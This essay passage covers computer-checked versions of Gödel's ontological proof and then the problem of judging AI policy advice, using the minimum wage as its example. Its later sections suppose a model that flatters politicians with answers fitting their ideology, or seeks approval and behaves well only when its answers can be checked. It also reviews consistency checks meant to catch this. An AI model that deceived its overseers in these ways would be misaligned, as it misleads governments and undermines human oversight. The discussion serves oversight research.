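In August 2013, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo announced in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* that they had checked Scott's version in two proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq), and confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Nitpick, a program that searches for small examples, also found a situation in which all five axioms are true, with one possible world and one being, which is God-like. The axioms are therefore consistent, which matters because contradictory axioms would prove anything. But the example doesn't show that the axioms are true of our world.

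The computers' results also narrowed philosophers' old objection to Gödel's use of S5, a strong logic of possibility and necessity. *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* reports that the argument needs only a weaker logic, in which if one world is possible from the standpoint of another, the reverse also holds. The paper calls the criticism of S5 "provably pointless". A critic who rejects even this weaker principle can still object, because Nitpick found a counterexample to the argument when that principle is dropped.

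Gödel's own version has a worse problem, because its axioms and definitions contradict each other. The definition of essence in his 1970 manuscript doesn't require a thing to have the property that is its essence. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from oneself implies every other property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. If anything had necessary existence, something would then have to differ from itself. So nothing could have necessary existence. But axiom 5 makes necessary existence a positive property, and the proof shows that every positive property could belong to something.

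Philosophers had discussed the argument since the early 1970s without noticing this contradiction. An automated prover, LEO-II, found it in 2013. Its output was hard to follow, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, describe the lengthy work of understanding and reconstructing it in Isabelle. Scott had added the missing requirement to his version because it seemed natural, and so had avoided the contradiction without knowing about it. Gödel had included the requirement in some earlier notes, so he may have left it out by mistake.

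### Whatever is true is necessarily true

Scott's axioms also imply that everything true is necessarily true, which many people find unacceptable. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. Then a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains in Vienna. Being God-like necessarily implies all of that being's properties, and a God-like being exists in every possible world, so it is raining in Vienna in every possible world. The same reasoning applies to every other fact, including the choices people make.

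Philosophers call this modal collapse, and some see it as an argument against free will. Jordan Howard Sobel derived it by hand in 1987, and the provers confirmed it. Anyone who believes things could have turned out differently must reject at least one of the axioms. But Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel welcomed the result, so not everyone would consider it a refutation.

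Other philosophers changed the argument to avoid the collapse. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019), in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, confirmed by computer that two such versions, by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting, avoid it. Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that any theory leads to collapse if its positive properties roughly satisfy axioms 1 and 2 and a God-like being has exactly those properties.

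In *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, Benzmüller (2026) answered with a counterexample, which he checked in Isabelle with help from the AI model Claude. The counterexample has two possible worlds and one being that exists in both. A property counts as positive in a world if the being has it there. The being is God-like in both worlds, and its existence is necessary, but it can rain in one world and not in the other. Axiom 4 is false in this example because existing while it rains is positive in only one of the worlds. Benzmüller proved that, for theories of this general kind, adding axiom 4 always brings back the collapse.

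A believer can therefore avoid the collapse by giving up axiom 4. But "positive" in this example just means "had by this one being", so being God-like doesn't make that being special. Benzmüller acknowledges that a version of the argument could keep the formal definition of God while "positive" covered much less than Anselm meant by greatness. He also writes that the formal work doesn't settle whether justifying the premise that a God-like being is possible requires already accepting that one exists.

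### How an atheist can accept the proof

Axioms 1 and 2 imply that a property can be positive only if something could have it. Many atheists think that nothing could be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* explains, they will therefore deny that these properties are positive, and some will deny that necessary existence is. *Ontological Arguments* concludes that, without an independent way to tell which properties are positive, this "looks like game over" for arguments like Gödel's.

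A simpler argument from the same entry shows the difficulty more clearly. Its premises are that God possibly exists, and that if God exists, God exists necessarily. In S5 it follows that God necessarily exists. But if we keep the second premise and replace the first with the premise that God possibly doesn't exist, it follows that God's existence is impossible. A proof checker would accept both arguments, although they can't both have true premises. To choose between them, we need a reason to think that God's existence is possible rather than that God's non-existence is, and neither derivation provides one.

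Benzmüller and Scott rewrote the axioms in terms of "negative" instead of "positive" properties and derived the necessary existence of an "Evil-like" being. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being, because only the labels have changed. The computer can't check whether a label fits, just as it can't check whether a Lean theorem's name matches its statement.

So a valid proof rules out accepting all the premises while rejecting the conclusion, but it leaves each reader to decide which to give up. We can put a number on this. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, so

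P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + … + P(premise 5 false)

Someone who is 95% sure of each of the five axioms must be at least 75% sure that a God-like being exists. Someone who gives that conclusion only a 5% chance must have doubts about the axioms that total at least 95%, an average of at least 19% each. A person who was 95% sure of each axiom and 5% sure of the conclusion therefore learns from the proof that these beliefs are inconsistent, and could fix this either by becoming a believer or by losing confidence in the axioms.

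Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write that discussing the argument's concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility". Computers have since helped to find simpler variants of the argument, and in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* Benzmüller leaves it to theologians and philosophers to investigate them.

### Advice on the minimum wage

AI advice on policy can have the same structure. Suppose a government asks a model whether to abolish the minimum wage, and the model argues as follows:

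1. Abolishing the minimum wage would create jobs and lower some people's pay, with no other important effects.
2. The new jobs would do more good than the lower pay would do harm.
3. Of two policies, a government should choose the one that does more good overall.
4. So the government should abolish the minimum wage.

A program could confirm at once that the conclusion follows. The first premise is an economic claim that evidence can support or undermine. The second weighs one person's job against another person's pay. The third is a moral theory that many philosophers reject, some because they think it matters who gains and who loses. A reader who is sure the minimum wage should stay can take the argument as a reason to doubt one of the premises. Another model could derive the opposite conclusion just as validly by replacing the second premise with its opposite. If the prover can choose any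 premises, a judge who checks only validity will accept any false conclusion.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* uses the minimum wage to illustrate a related danger. A model might come to know far more about the subject than any person does, yet give politicians an answer that suits the ideology of the day instead of the one it believes. Asking for a valid argument wouldn't expose the flattery, because the model could start from premises its audience already holds and so is least likely to question.

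The people who grade a model's answers can also introduce bias without meaning to. The post gives the example of a conservative grader who has no strong opinion on the minimum wage but feels that government should stay small, and grades accordingly. Its author suggests training on questions that graders have few preconceptions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. This should reduce the bias, but the author expects some to remain because almost every research question touches on somebody's ideology.

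### Looking for contradictions

LEO-II could show that something was wrong with Gödel's manuscript without any information about whether God exists. In the same way, a judge can ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models whose answers people can't mark as right or wrong. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and worse over the years, although a record can only improve. A model making bail decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his or her criminal record.

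Forecasts can conflict in ways that are harder to spot. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a country will abolish its minimum wage, a 50% chance that unemployment will fall if it does, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 25%, which is half of 50%. If the model had to accept bets at these odds, someone could make money from it whatever happened:

| Bet against the model | Abolished, unemployment falls | Abolished, unemployment doesn't fall | Not abolished |
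|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for 40p a ticket that pays £1 if both happen | −60p | +40p | +40p |
| Buy for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if unemployment falls, with a refund if the minimum wage stays | +50p | −50p | 0 |
| Buy for 25p a ticket that pays 50p if the country abolishes the minimum wage | +25p | +25p | −25p |
| Total | +15p | +15p | +15p |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this idea to test models, with a scoring rule in place of tickets. For each set of linked forecasts, it calculates the bets that would give an arbitrageur, someone who profits from mismatched prices, the same gain in every outcome. The larger this guaranteed gain, the less consistent the forecasts are.

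A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Consistency proves much less. Forecasts of 50%, 50% and 25% are consistent, but so are forecasts of 90%, 90% and 81%, which describe very different futures. Scott's axioms are also consistent, but that doesn't show they are true.

A judge could test a model's policy advice by asking it about the minimum wage twice, once as an aide to a left-wing politician and once as an aide to a right-wing one. If its estimate of job losses changes, the model is adjusting facts to please its audience. A different recommendation would be less suspicious, because the two politicians may want different things. But a model that gave everyone the most popular answer would pass this test. Rewarding a model for passing such tests might also make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

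### Trusting a model because of its record

People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, because those experts have been right before. The post on training AI suggests building a similar track record for AI models. Developers could keep everything written after 2020 out of a model's training, then test whether it forecasts later events better than people can and rediscovers the main results of major research fields.

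The post argues that people could then trust the model on questions that nobody can check. Even when people can't grade an answer, they can often tell whether a model changes its mind when it should and identifies the important uncertainties. They can reward these habits on easier questions and use the forecasts to confirm that the habits lead to accurate beliefs. If the model is mostly trying to do its job, it should keep these habits on harder questions. Several models with slightly different training could then do the equivalent of many months of research and debate on an important question and give a combined answer. Even if imperfect, that answer would be worth following if it was better than the one people would have reached by themselves.

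This is a sensible standard, and we apply it to human advisers. The difficulty is that it assumes the model is trying to do its job. The author accepts that a model whose real goal was human approval could build the same record, so developers would need separate evidence about its motives.

A commenter on the post added that a model may be able to tell whether it is working on a problem whose answer people know. To prevent this, developers would have to withhold so much knowledge that the model might be of little use as a researcher. Another commenter pointed out that the most troublesome work contains subtle mistakes that take longer to find than redoing the work. The author replied that a model trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them too, at least those that people can recognise, but this again depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody can check.

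If a model has answered 300 checkable questions without a mistake, we can be fairly confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1%, but its error rate on other kinds could be much higher.

Two models could correctly answer every question people can check and still disagree about one that people can't check. Their records would be identical, so further correct answers would give us no reason to prefer one model to the other. At least one of them would be wrong about the disputed question despite its perfect record.

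People can sometimes turn a disagreement about what will happen into something checkable. Suppose two models disagree about whether abolishing the minimum wage will have lowered or raised unemployment eight years from now. A judge can learn roughly when their predictions diverge by repeatedly halving the period, as the debaters did to find the error in the count of primes. If the predictions diverge within months, people may be able to wait and see which model is right, but if they agree for the first five years, the answer will come too late for a decision that has to be made now.

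### When there may be no fact to find

Two models could also agree on every effect of abolishing the minimum wage, however far ahead they forecast, and still give opposite advice. This might happen because only one of them treats jobs for some people as justifying lower pay for others, a disagreement that no forecast can resolve.

Some philosophers think there is nothing to discover in a dispute like this. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values don't exist, and that moral claims are mistaken because they presuppose such values. Others think that moral statements express attitudes, such as approval, and don't describe facts at all. Moral realists disagree with both views and believe in moral facts, including some that people may not have recognised yet. Most believers and atheists, by contrast, agree that whether God exists doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it.

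If there are no moral facts, we can't measure a judge's false-pass rate on basic value judgements, because there are no correct ones to distinguish from incorrect ones. Training a model to seek the truth wouldn't teach it which values to hold, and any confident recommendation it gave would depend on values it picked up in training. The model could still work out what follows from values that people supply. For instance, a government might decide that one new job is worth a 5% pay cut for up to ten other workers. The model could estimate the numbers of jobs and pay cuts and derive a recommendation. People could check the derivation, test at least some of the estimates, and see how the recommendation changes if they replace ten with five.

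If realists are right, a government that insists on its own values could be making a moral mistake, and a more capable model might be able to detect it. Realists therefore have more reason to take seriously a valid argument for an unwelcome moral conclusion. But they have no established answers to check the conclusion against either, and they disagree about how anyone comes to know a moral fact. Like a reader of Gödel's proof, they have to weigh the premises against the conclusion without a test that would settle either.
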